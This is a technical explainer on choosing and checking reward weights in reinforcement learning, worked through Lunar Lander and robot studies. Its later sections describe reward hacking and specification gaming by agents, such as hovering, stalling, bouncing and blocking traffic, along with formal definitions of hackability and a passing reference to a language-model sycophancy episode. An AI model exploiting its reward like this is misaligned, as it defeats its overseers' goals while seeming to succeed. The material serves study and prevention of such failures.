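Weights that work well in one setting may not work in another. In the course-correction example, suppose the craft now starts further to the side, so that the miss is 21.6 / F. With the weight still at 100, the best policy fires for 85 frames and misses by 0.25, which is outside the flags. The weight must rise to 200 to bring the miss back to 0.18.

The designer should make that change if they picked 100 because it put the craft on the pad, since it no longer does. If 100 reflects how much the team values accuracy, the weight should stay, because landing farther from the target is the right response to a harder start.

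A change of vehicle can require much larger adjustments. *AMOR*, by Alegre and colleagues, controls both an animated humanoid and a two-legged robot, and gives each reward term a basic scale before applying any weights. The scale for matching joint positions is seven times as large for the robot as for the humanoid, and the scale for penalizing abrupt changes in the motor commands is 150,000 times as large. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the two bodies are controlled, but copying the scales from one to the other would fail. *AMOR* also reports that terms for smooth movement usually need much more weight on a physical robot than in simulation. With equal weights, the physical robot's joints jittered noticeably more than the simulated ones.

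Booth and colleagues found that people can overfit a reward function to the learning algorithm they are using. A designer tries some weights, sees how well the agent learns and keeps the ones that work, so the final weights partly compensate for that algorithm's weaknesses. Another algorithm, or the same one with a different learning rate, may do better with different weights. Training agents on the final candidate weights with a second algorithm is a reasonable check, though it doubles the computation.

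### Eleven people tune Lunar Lander

When Knox and colleagues published their driving audit in 2021, they knew of no research into the consequences of tuning rewards by trial and error. In a later study of the practice by Booth and colleagues, more than half of the 30 experts got the reward function wrong, though they had only four numbers to set.

The Lunar Lander study with 11 practitioners gives a closer view. The running score that six of them saw is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). To calculate it, the program takes pairs of recorded flights, works out which flight in each pair has the higher return under the proposed weights, and compares the answers with an expert's choices:

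TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the weights and the expert's judgment agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the weights, and Y is the number that tie only in the expert's judgment. Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q) / (P + Q), so agreement on 12 of 15 pairs gives 0.6.

The score is quick to compute because it needs no training. Muslimani and colleagues first tested it in 2025 on people choosing between ready-made reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty grid world. In the later Lunar Lander study, they trained agents on each participant's final weights and ran 125 test landings per participant, counting a landing as successful if at least one leg touched the pad.

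| Feedback | Final TAC | Landings on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns only | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Returns only | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Returns only | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Returns only | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Returns only | 0.64 | 99.2% | 86 |
| Returns and TAC | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Returns and TAC | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Returns and TAC | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Returns and TAC | 0.73 | 16.8% | 55 |
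| Returns and TAC | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Returns and TAC | 0.81 | 99.2% | 89 |

The groups averaged the 20 and 63 per cent given earlier, after about 50 and 44 adjustments. The 20 per cent comes from a single participant, and one more success in that group would have raised its average to about 40 per cent. The difference between the groups is statistically significant despite their small size (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Participants who saw the score also rated the work as about 30 per cent less demanding.

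Muslimani and colleagues list the individual weights in full, and these help explain the failures. Three participants gave a weight the wrong sign. One rewarded the lander for crashing, and the other two rewarded it for moving away from the pad. These three have the lowest TAC scores in the table, so the score does detect gross mistakes.

However, a high score doesn't guarantee that agents can learn from a reward. One participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and set every other weight to zero. This reward scored 0.73 for agreement with the expert, but agents trained on it landed on the pad in only 16.8 per cent of tests, presumably because they had nothing to learn from before their first landing. Lunar Lander's own reward scores 0.62, but agents trained on it reached the pad every time.

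The success rate also ignores fuel. Four of the six participants with the score gave both engines a weight of zero, including two whose agents landed almost perfectly. Their weights define an easier problem than the one in this example, since they leave out one of its three goals.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

After so many adjustments by hand, the obvious next step is to let a program find weights that match the expert's choices. The usual method turns the difference between two flights' returns, G₁ and G₂, into a probability that the expert prefers the first:

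probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

The program then adjusts the weights to make the expert's actual choices as probable as possible, which is called minimising the cross-entropy loss. The weakness of this method is that a comparison the weights get badly wrong keeps its full influence on the adjustment, even if the expert clicked on the wrong clip by mistake.

Soft-TAC, the alternative that Muslimani and colleagues propose, minimises

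1 − average of y × tanh(G₁ − G₂)

Here y is 1 if the expert preferred the first flight and −1 otherwise. Because tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, a pair that the weights get badly wrong has almost no further influence on them. In a small test with five comparisons, one of them deliberately mislabelled, the single weight rose to about 2.3 under Soft-TAC and hardly rose under cross-entropy. However, Soft-TAC can't distinguish a mistaken label from a correct one that the current weights strongly contradict.

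For the lander, one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips. Over ten training runs, the craft came down on the pad in 70 per cent of landings with the weights learned by Soft-TAC and 50 per cent with those learned by cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Soft-TAC did better than the participants who tuned without the score and about as well as those who had it, and nobody had to adjust its weights by hand.

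The ten sets of Soft-TAC weights all fit the comparisons well, with TAC scores between 0.81 and 0.88, but they imply very different trade-offs. The bonus for a safe landing ranges from about 2 to 16 times the weight on distance, and three of the ten sets reward the lander for firing its main engine. The expert had judged the clips mainly on landing accuracy, so the comparisons evidently contained little information about how much fuel use should matter. More comparisons of the same kind might not help. The expert would need to compare pairs in which both craft land equally well but one burns more fuel. Alternatively, the team could decide for itself how much fuel matters relative to the other goals, fix the fuel weight accordingly, and learn only the remaining weights.

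In Gran Turismo, the two losses led to the progress weights of 0.5 and about 7 described above, so the choice of loss can change a weight about fourteenfold on the same data. The experiment's 1,429 comparisons came from lap times, not from people, so it didn't test how well the method works with human judgments.

### Choosing the weights after training

Training a new agent for every adjustment to the weights is slow. Alegre and colleagues avoid this by giving the policy the weights as input, alongside the state. At the start of each training episode, their program draws seven random weights that add up to 1 and keeps them for the whole episode. A second network estimates the future return from each of the seven terms separately, and the program combines these estimates using the current weights. Over many episodes, the policy learns how to behave under any mixture of weights. After training,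 an operator can change the weights and see the behaviour change immediately.

Training took about five days on one graphics processor. The team then spent about a day adjusting the weights on a real robot until it could perform a double pirouette. The robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start, to build up enough spin, and more weight on smoothness at the end. This would have been impractical if each adjustment had required another five days of training.

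The flexible policy is harder to learn. An agent trained on one fixed set of weights improved faster and still outperformed the flexible policy on that set when training ended. A team that already knows how it wants to trade off landing, precision and fuel use may therefore do better with training on fixed weights.

*MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) cuts the training time by using a hypernetwork and running thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor. The hypernetwork takes the reward weights as input and outputs the parameters of a policy network for those weights. For a simulated humanoid with six goals, including efficiency and smoothness, training took about 2 hours and 11 minutes. In the resulting policies, the robot walked faster and more efficiently when it swung its arms, a link the designers hadn't specified.

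On five standard tasks, their method was 26 to 271 times faster than an older one that ran on ordinary processors, and up to 19 times faster than *AMOR*, measured by the time taken to match the weakest method's final result. On the simplest task, a running cheetah, *AMOR* was faster, taking 54 seconds compared with 144. Janwani and colleagues note that their method can't find compromises where the Pareto front curves inward, because it uses weighted sums, and that somebody must still write a formula for each goal beforehand.

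Faster training makes it more practical to choose among finished policies, as Hayes and colleagues recommend. For a lander, a team could train once, fly the policy from the same fifty starts under a range of weights, and choose the weights from a table of the resulting miss distances, fuel use and crashes.

Two other approaches reuse earlier training. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) starts with agents that each specialise in one goal. The method finds a gap between the trade-offs already available and chooses weights that target it. A new policy then learns to imitate the specialists' recorded actions, favouring those that score well under these weights.

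According to the abstract, the method needs only 0.001 per cent as much additional simulation as established methods. According to the introduction, other methods use up to 1,000 times more, which would make it 0.1 per cent. Both figures are small, but they exclude the specialists' own training, and the team must already have the specialists' recorded flights and return estimates. The method might suit the lander poorly, because a specialist in saving fuel would hardly fire its engines and its records would contain few useful landings.

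Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy on a large collection of recorded robot movements and then adapt it to a new robot with a few more recordings. The policy did better than earlier methods on most of the benchmark tasks. An operator can give it numerical weights or an instruction such as "run economically". The researchers generated the training instructions from the numerical weights using fixed templates, so the experiments provide little evidence of how the policy would handle a request in an operator's own words.

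### Removing conflicts during training

Even with sensible weights, training can go wrong because the reward terms require different changes to the policy. Each term has a gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters improves that term fastest. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that a small step along one makes the other term worse.

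Munn and colleagues remove the conflicting part of the lower-priority gradient. If h is the gradient of the more important term and g that of the less important one, they replace g with

g − (g · h / |h|²) × h

Suppose a lander's policy had only two parameters, with a precision gradient of (1, 0) and a fuel gradient of (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which does not improve precision. The formula changes the fuel gradient to (0, 1), so the new sum is (1, 1). A small step in that direction improves precision and leaves fuel use about the same.

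In this scheme, terms for completing the task take priority over terms that restrain behaviour, such as penalties on motor effort. Two terms of the same kind adjust to each other symmetrically.

On 13 robot tasks, the method's returns were on average 4.6 per cent higher than those of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, with improvements on ten tasks. Most of the average gain came from two tasks with many conflicts, which improved by 19 and 34 per cent. The other eleven improved by about 0.6 per cent on average. Adding two tasks that the researchers designed themselves raised the overall gain to 9.5 per cent, mainly because a running humanoid improved by about 80 per cent. Training took up to 54 per cent longer, and results varied more from run to run.

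The method also changes what the weights mean. In ordinary training, the policy settles where the gradients of the weighted terms cancel. If the precision gradient is (1, 0) and the fuel gradient is (−1, 0), the policy has reached the trade-off that the designer chose. The formula changes this fuel gradient to (0, 0), so training keeps increasing both precision and fuel use. This is useful if the fuel penalty is only there to discourage waste, but it overrides a carefully chosen trade-off.

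An older method uses no weights on the reward terms. For each goal, Abdolmaleki and colleagues work out how the policy should change to serve that goal alone, limit the size of the change, and then fit one policy to all the results. A larger limit gives the goal more influence. Multiplying a reward term by ten makes no difference, so the designer needn't know how large the terms are. But the limits don't set an exchange rate between goals, so a team willing to burn fuel for 5,000 frames to prevent a crash has no direct way to turn that preference into a limit.

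### Rewards written by language models

Designers can also have a language model write the whole reward function. Eureka, introduced by Ma and colleagues in 2023, established this approach. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), the model receives the simulation's source code and a task description, then writes a reward function as a program. After an agent has trained on it, the model reads a summary of the training statistics and revises the program. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

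Each revision can change the terms as well as their weights, which none of the methods above can do. But every candidate needs its own training run. In the standard configuration, which *MLREF* (2026) reproduces, Eureka writes 16 candidates in each of five rounds, for 80 runs. If each run took the 2.5 million frames that Simmons and colleagues allowed their lander agents, the search would use 200 million frames, or about 46 days of simulated flight. That is practical for a small simulation but much less so for a detailed one.

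Later systems mostly try to get more out of each run. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidates in a tree and uses its runs on the most promising branches. *MLREF* reuses parts of earlier reward functions. It repeats the search three times and keeps the best result, so a fair comparison has to count the runs from all three searches.

CARD, a 2025 system covered in the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), revises the reward code using feedback from recorded behaviour, without a new training run each round. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) skips reward functions and has the model rewrite the robot's control program after every trial. This approach takes less time and compute, but its best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from extensive training.

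Some researchers have shortened the search. For one comparison, *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) limited a Eureka-style search to two rounds of two candidates, each trained from scratch in 4,096 parallel simulations. Four attempts leave little room to correct mistakes, so a poor result from such a short search is weak evidence against the approach.

The kind of feedback also matters. According to *RDA*, Eureka's model receives only the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward term, while *RDA* also uses a model to examine the agent's movements visually. A lander could use a lot of fuel because it descends slowly, hovers over the pad or makes a long sideways correction near the ground. Each problem needs a different change to the reward, but the three summary numbers may be similar in every case.

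None of these systems removes the need to set trade-offs between the goals, because each still needs a test to choose the best candidate. If that test counts only safe landings on the pad, a reward that produces ten seconds of needless hovering scores the same as one that produces none. The team has to include the weight it gives fuel in the test, or state it in the instructions and check the fuel figures itself.

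## When one term dominates, and how to detect it

A reward term is dominant when its effect is so large that the policy neglects the other goals. Badly chosen weights can cause much worse behaviour than hovering for ten needless seconds, which wastes fuel but still ends in a landing. The lander's behaviour usually shows which term is responsible.

| Term that is too large | What the lander does | Sign in the logs |
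|---|---|---|
| Fuel penalty | Never fires its engine and falls | Fuel use drops to zero while nearly every flight crashes |
| Crash penalty | Hovers | Episodes run to the time limit and end in neither a landing nor a crash |
| Time penalty | Crashes quickly | Episodes get shorter and the return rises, but landings don't become more common |
| Distance penalty | Reaches the pad fast or tilted | Miss distance shrinks while touchdown speed and tilt grow |
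| Leg-contact bonus | Bounces | Many separate ground contacts in each episode |

The return can rise during training in all five cases, so a designer who records only the return will miss them.

### Robots that save energy by doing less

Several documented cases of an excessive energy penalty involve walking robots. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to walk and save energy on the AlienGo, a four-legged robot. With an energy weight of 0.5, the robot sank into a crouch because its motors produced too little torque to hold it up. A smaller robot, the Go1, had walked stably with the same kind of reward at weights up to 1. This is a single illustrative run, but it is another case where a weight that worked on one robot failed on another.

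Removing the energy penalty doesn't solve the problem. The team's own controller uses one network to choose the gait and another to move the joints, and only the first is trained to save energy. Without the energy term, the controller used 10 to 14 times as much energy on flat ground, relative to the robot's weight and speed.

*Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (Li, Bhimwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a trade-off much closer to the lander's. The robot drives on two wheels and uses propellers to help it climb steps. With the propellers off, it never climbed a 6-centimetre step. The researchers trained a policy without an energy penalty, then continued training from that point with five different energy weights.

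| Energy weight | Attempts that climbed at least one step | Energy used when climbing one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% | 740 J |
| 4 | 39.8% | 658 J |
| 8 | 11.8% | 505 J |

At a weight of 6, the success rate was about the same as at 4, so most of the collapse came between 6 and 8. The energy figure improved throughout, so anyone who judged by it alone would have picked the worst climber. Li and colleagues trained only once at each weight, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain. They chose a weight of 4, which leaves some margin.

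The stair-climbing study also compared energy use only among attempts that climbed the same number of steps, because a robot that gives up early uses little energy. For the lander, the equivalent measure is fuel per safe landing, since average fuel per flight would make a policy that never fires the engines look the most efficient.

The change isn't always so abrupt. *LoComposition* (2026) tested a range of energy weights on a four-legged robot and reported that higher weights saved energy but limited the robot to easier terrain. It used the strongest penalty tested that still preserved most of the robot's ability to cross difficult terrain.

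Robots can also stand still because of when the penalties occur. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot earned its main reward for being at a target when the episode ended, and received penalties along the way, mostly while walking. Discounting gave later penalties less weight, so the robot waited until the last moment and then ran. The researchers added a penalty for stalling.

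### The fuel penalty at which falling beats landing

For Lunar Lander, the constants in *lunar_lander.py* are enough to calculate when the fuel penalty dominates. We assume that the craft starts upright and at rest above the centre of the pad and moves only vertically, and that the return is undiscounted.

If the engine never fires, the craft falls 9.4 units under a gravity of 10 units per second squared. It hits the ground at √(2 × 10 × 9.4) = 13.7 units per second. The code scales this speed to 1.83, which lowers the score by 183 points. The craft also gains 141 points for reaching the pad and gets −100 on the last frame:

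free fall = 141 − 183 − 100 = −142

This ignores any points for a leg that touches the ground just before the body does. The clean landing in the first section earns 261 points before fuel is counted.

As in the earlier Moon example, the landing that uses the least fuel is a free fall followed by a full burn. Each frame of thrust adds 0.35 units per second of upward speed and gravity removes 0.2, so the craft slows by about 7.5 units per second every second. If v is the speed at which the burn starts, the two phases together must cover the full height:

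v² / (2 × 10) + v² / (2 × 7.5) = 9.4

This gives v = 9.0, and the burn lasts 9.0 / 7.5 = 1.2 seconds, or 60 frames. With a fuel penalty of c points a frame, the landing returns 261 − 60c. It ties with free fall when

c = (261 + 142) / 60 = 6.7

Above a fuel penalty of 6.7 points a frame, about 22 times the default of 0.3, the best vertical policy is never to fire. Braking only part of the way doesn't help either, because a frame of thrust reduces the impact speed by at most 0.35 units per second, which is worth 4.7 points.

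No real policy times its burn perfectly. A landing with 100 frames of thrust falls behind free fall at 4.0 points a frame.

### Why learning can fail at a lower price

An untrained agent has no successful landings to learn from, so training can only compare falling with failed attempts that use fuel and still crash.

Suppose the agent picks among the four actions at random and happens to stay upright. It fires the main engine on a quarter of the frames, about 23, and hits the ground at 10.3 units per second instead of the 13.7 it would reach without firing. The slower impact saves 46 points, or 2 points for each frame of thrust. If the fuel penalty is more than 2 points per frame, random firing scores worse than not firing.

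At a fuel penalty of 3, ten times the default, the landing that uses the least fuel returns 81 and free fall returns −142, so the reward clearly favours landing. But random firing returns about −165, which is worse than free fall, so the agent learns early on to use the engine less. This makes it less likely to discover a landing.

Badly timed thrust makes this worse. Firing the engine for one frame a third of a second into the fall, when the craft is moving at a quarter of its eventual impact speed, saves only about 1.2 points. Thrust while tilted is even less useful.

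Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training their robot to climb first and adding the energy penalty afterwards. *LoComposition* raises the energy weight during training. Neither method changes the final trade-off, so neither can fix a reward that really does favour falling.

### Hovering, quick crashes, bad arrivals and bouncing

A large crash penalty makes a lander hover if landing attempts are still unreliable. Suppose the craft descends to just above the pad and hovers there until the 1,000-frame limit. This takes about 572 frames of thrust, and the fuel penalty of 172 reduces its return from 141 to −31. A normal landing returns 231. With the default crash penalty, an attempt that brakes well but tips over at the last moment returns about 11, so trying to land scores higher than hovering even if every attempt ends this way.

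If the designer raises the crash penalty to 1,000, the failed attempt returns −889. With success probability p, an attempt is worth

231p − 889(1 − p)

This exceeds −31 only if p is above 77 per cent. Discounting can also favour hovering, as an earlier section showed, so a designer who sees hovering should check γ before changing the crash penalty.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a similar case in an experiment that rewarded the plane in the Atari game Riverraid for surviving without shooting. Some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying anywhere.

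A time penalty has the opposite effect, because crashing ends the episode and stops the penalties. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this for a simulated pendulum. When the agent received only penalties and the episode ended if the pendulum strayed too far, driving the pendulum out of bounds to avoid further penalties became a local optimum. Giving the agent a bonus for each step it survived removed this optimum. Gaudet and his colleagues used the same remedy when their Mars lander tipped itself over.

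In Lunar Lander, a landing with 100 frames of thrust takes about 175 frames, while free fall ends in a crash after 69. A time penalty has to reach about 3.5 points a frame before free fall scores higher than this landing. But if an agent crashes every time, any time penalty favours crashing sooner.

The training software can produce the same symptom. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts, notes that many imitation-learning programs wrongly assign a value of zero to the end of an episode. This biases the agent towards ending the episode early if the learned rewards are negative, and towards prolonging it if they are positive. *DERAIL* includes two tiny tasks to expose the fault, identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other. A program biased towards ending early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

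If the weight on distance is too large, where the craft touches down matters more than how well it lands. Suppose the craft is close to the ground, halfway between the pad and the edge of the screen. Landing there earns 120 points for leg contact and the final frame. Crashing at the pad loses 100 points but gains half the distance weight. Ignoring fuel and impact speed, crashing at the pad therefore scores higher than landing away from it once the distance weight, which is 100 by default, exceeds 440.

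Legged robots have learned similar arrivals. *Advanced Skills* reports that, without a safeguard in the task reward, its robot jumped or leaned towards the target at the last instant. The simulated episode then ended, but a real robot would have fallen. Li and colleagues found that judging arrivals by horizontal distance alone raised the apparent success rate by a factor of up to 6.3, largely because it counted robots that had fallen over or were still rotating. Their training reward gives the arrival bonus only when the robot is simultaneously close to the goal, at the right height, upright and nearly still.

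A bonus for leg contact causes bouncing if the agent can earn it at every touchdown. Without Lunar Lander's deduction for losing contact, a half-second hop would lose about 4 points for 14 frames of thrust and earn 20 when both legs touched down again. Seven hops would net more than the 100 points for coming to rest. Pan and colleagues cite a similar case in the game Pong, where an agent trained on a learned reward hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

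Rewards for good posture can have a similar effect, because the robot stops earning them when it finishes the task. In Li and colleagues' set-up, a robot could earn about 9 points a step without making progress, and an episode lasted up to 600 steps. A robot that reached its goal after 150 steps would give up about 4,050 points to collect a bonus of 1,000. They therefore added 9 points to the goal bonus for every step remaining.

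### Scoring a few flights before training

When an agent falls or hovers, either the reward favours that behaviour or training has failed to find something better. The two causes need different repairs, because extra training won't fix a bad reward and changing the weights of a sound one can introduce a fault.

The designer can tell them apart by calculating the returns of a few hand-made flights, preferably before any training, much as Knox and colleagues tested the driving rewards. The table gives the returns for four vertical flights, under the same assumptions as before. In the hovering flight, the craft stays just above the pad until the time limit.

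| Flight | Default reward | Fuel penalty of 3 | Fuel penalty of 7 | Crash penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, 60 engine frames | 243 | 81 | −159 | 243 |
| Landing, 100 engine frames | 231 | −39 | −439 | 231 |
| Hovering | −31 | −1,575 | −3,863 | −31 |
| Free fall | −142 | −142 | −142 | −1,042 |

The reward is wrong if a bad flight scores higher than the best landing, which happens only with the fuel penalty of 7. With a penalty of 3, both landings beat free fall, so an agent that never fires has a learning problem. Suitable fixes include introducing the fuel penalty later or starting from the hand-written policy. An agent that hovers under a crash penalty of 1,000 also has a learning problem, unless even a well-trained lander would fail more than 23 per cent of the time.

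The flights should all begin in the same state. Muslimani and colleagues proved in 2025 that potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of outcomes only if those outcomes share the same distribution of starting states. The designer should also use the discount factor from training, because a different one can change the ranking.

This test takes almost no effort, but it covers only the flights that somebody thought to include. Few people would have included a plane stuck at the start of a level because of a bug. Passing the test makes a faulty reward less likely, but the designer still has to watch what the trained agent does.

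### Recording each term separately

During training, the program should keep recording each reward term's total per episode, along with crash rate, miss distance, touchdown speed, tilt, fuel use and duration. For Lunar Lander, this means splitting the score into its distance, speed, tilt and contact parts.

The table shows how this helps at a fuel penalty of 3. Each column gives the points an agent gains or loses by using its engine, compared with free fall.

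| Reward term | Cheapest landing | Random firing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +183 | +46 |
| Leg contact | +20 | 0 |
| Last frame | +200 | 0 |
| Fuel | −180 | −69 |
| Total | +223 | −23 |

The zero for the last frame shows that no attempt has yet ended in a landing, so the agent has had no chance to learn what it can gain by using fuel. The total for random firing suggests that the fuel penalty is too large, but doesn't prove it.

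In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the same idea to individual decisions, in a paper called *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. Many agents estimate the future return of each available action and choose the highest. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate estimate for each term and adds them up to choose. For any two actions, the difference can then be split by term:

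difference for a term = estimate if the engine fires − estimate if it doesn't

If a falling lander keeps its engine off, these differences show whether the agent predicted high fuel use or little benefit from braking. The differences explain the agent's choice, but the estimates behind them may be wrong. Comparing the estimates with the totals from actual flights will show whether they are.

Knowing which terms conflict with people's judgments would also help. The alignment score that Muslimani and colleagues tested on Lunar Lander covers only the whole reward, and they leave a version for individual terms to future work. Until then, a designer can set each weight to zero in turn and see which of the expert's comparisons the reward then gets wrong.

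### What stronger agents do with faulty rewards

A reward that works with one agent may fail with a more capable one. Pan and colleagues tested this with nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in the video game Riverraid. They trained each agent on one of these proxy rewards and judged it by a different reward, which they treated as the true goal. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the simulation.

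| Fault in the proxy reward | Rewards tested | True return fell with larger networks | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Goal measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic simulation, the true goal included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks let a car from a side road merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the side road instead. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the waiting car made no progress.

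Wrong weights did the least harm in this sample, though four cases are too few for a general rule. In the one harmful case, the penalty on changing lanes was too small. The table counts only the effect of larger networks. In Riverraid, too small a weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but it did do harm when the agent trained for longer. The true return rose at first, then fell, so a short training run would have made the reward look sound.

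Checking that the proxy and the true goal usually agree isn't enough to detect exploitation either. In most of the simulations, episodes with a higher proxy return also tended to have a higher true return, even for agents exploiting the proxy. The correlation was negative only for the traffic reward based on average speed.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true return. They measured how far a new policy's actions differed from those of a policy people had already found acceptable. In the epidemic simulation, one measure gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 88 per cent of the time, while another did so only 45 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Every measure they tested fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. For a lander, comparing each new policy with the hand-written one could help someone choose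 which flights to watch, but they would still have to watch them.

In robot experiments in 2026, Li and colleagues kept the same network and starting policy and changed only the energy weight. Performance held steady and then collapsed. A designer who tests only the chosen weight won't know how close it is to such a drop, so it is worth training at least one policy with a noticeably larger weight. Language models can also change behaviour suddenly, as in the 2025 sycophancy episode covered in a later section.

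### A formal definition of reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this is possible. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the proxy reward and J₂(π) its average return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

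J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

The paper's main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point. If the designer leaves the kitchen out of the proxy reward, the proxy is still unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy while being worth less. If the designer also leaves out the bedroom, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although those two rooms are worth twice as much.

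Incorrect weights have the same effect. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a reward that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, equal weights rank cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen, although those two are worth only 2.5 together. As a rough rule, a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single thing left in the reward.

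Fuel fails this test for the careful and tight landers. If the true fuel penalty is 0.3, the tight lander is better, by 72 to 68, but dropping the fuel term makes the careful lander appear better, by 98 to 90.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that when the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

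The two landers show why. If the true fuel penalty is 0.1 and the proxy's is 0.15, the careful lander scores higher under both rewards, by 88 to 84 under the true reward and by 83 to 81 under the proxy. A third policy flies carefully 96.5 per cent of the time and otherwise aborts to orbit for a return of 0.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 84.0 | 81.0 |
| Careful, with 3.5% aborts | 84.9 | 80.1 |

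The policy with aborts scores higher under the true reward, and the tight one scores higher under the proxy. Policies that choose randomly can fill the gaps between other policies so finely that any change in the ratios of the weights reverses the ranking of some pair. Skalse and colleagues also prove that considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid this. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still ranks some policies above others.

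An imperfect weight may still do little harm, because the definition counts a reversal of any size, including the difference of less than one point here, and it counts policies that training would probably never produce. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. Still, a designer can't prove a reward safe just by showing that its weights are nearly right. Skalse and colleagues recommend treating a policy trained on an imperfect reward as a candidate that people should test before using.

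*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking that compares the optimised policy with a base policy, such as the one already in use. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that, under its assumptions, the best policy for its repaired reward does at least as well as the base policy.

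Whether a lander is hacking its reward depends on the base policy it is compared with. Suppose the true fuel penalty is 0.04, but the designer trains with 0.3 and gets the tight lander, whose true return is 87.6. This is an improvement over a base policy that uses 100 engine frames and crashes in 10 per cent of attempts, which has a true return of 76. But if the base policy is the careful lander, with a true return of 94, the tight lander is reward hacking.

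## Constraints and strict priorities in place of weights

In that last example, the lander crashed too often because the designer set the fuel penalty at 0.3 when it should have been 0.04. Few engineers could justify either number, but most know how much propellant the tank holds. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses one goal to maximise and uses figures like the tank's capacity to set limits on the others. With a strict priority order, the designer only ranks the goals, and a lower goal is used only to choose between policies that tie on every higher one.

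### A fuel budget instead of a fuel penalty

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning task, with its states, actions and rewards, is a Markov decision process. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit d:

maximise the average return, subject to average cost ≤ d

The usual method turns the limit back into a price, λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises

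L = average return − λ × (average cost − d)

and after each round of training the program updates the price:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (average cost − d)

η is the step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation" and notes that adding it to PPO requires only small code changes.

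Take the careful lander (100 engine frames, 1 per cent crashes) and the tight one (60 frames, 5 per cent). With landing and crashing at ±100 and no fuel penalty, they average 98 and 90 points. Now suppose the team allows an average of 80 frames per flight:

careful: 98 − λ × (100 − 80) = 98 − 20λ

tight: 90 − λ × (60 − 80) = 90 + 20λ

At λ = 0 the careful policy is better, but it is 20 frames over budget, so λ rises. Above 0.2 the tight policy is better and is 20 frames under budget, so λ falls. The correct value of λ is therefore 0.2, the fuel penalty at which the two policies tied when the designer set it by hand. Neither policy uses exactly 80 frames, so the best solution is to choose between them with a fair coin toss, as described earlier, which gives averages of 80 frames and 3 per cent crashes.

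The constraint has found a weight for the designer. It has also settled the choice of mixture, which a weight alone leaves open.

A fuel budget implies an exchange rate between fuel and crashes, just as a weight does, but the team learns the rate only after training, when it should check the multiplier. If the multiplier is 0.2 points a frame, the 200-point gap between landing and crashing equals 1,000 frames. A team that would burn 5,000 frames to prevent one crash has set its budget too low. It should raise the budget to 100 frames so that it can fly the careful policy every time.

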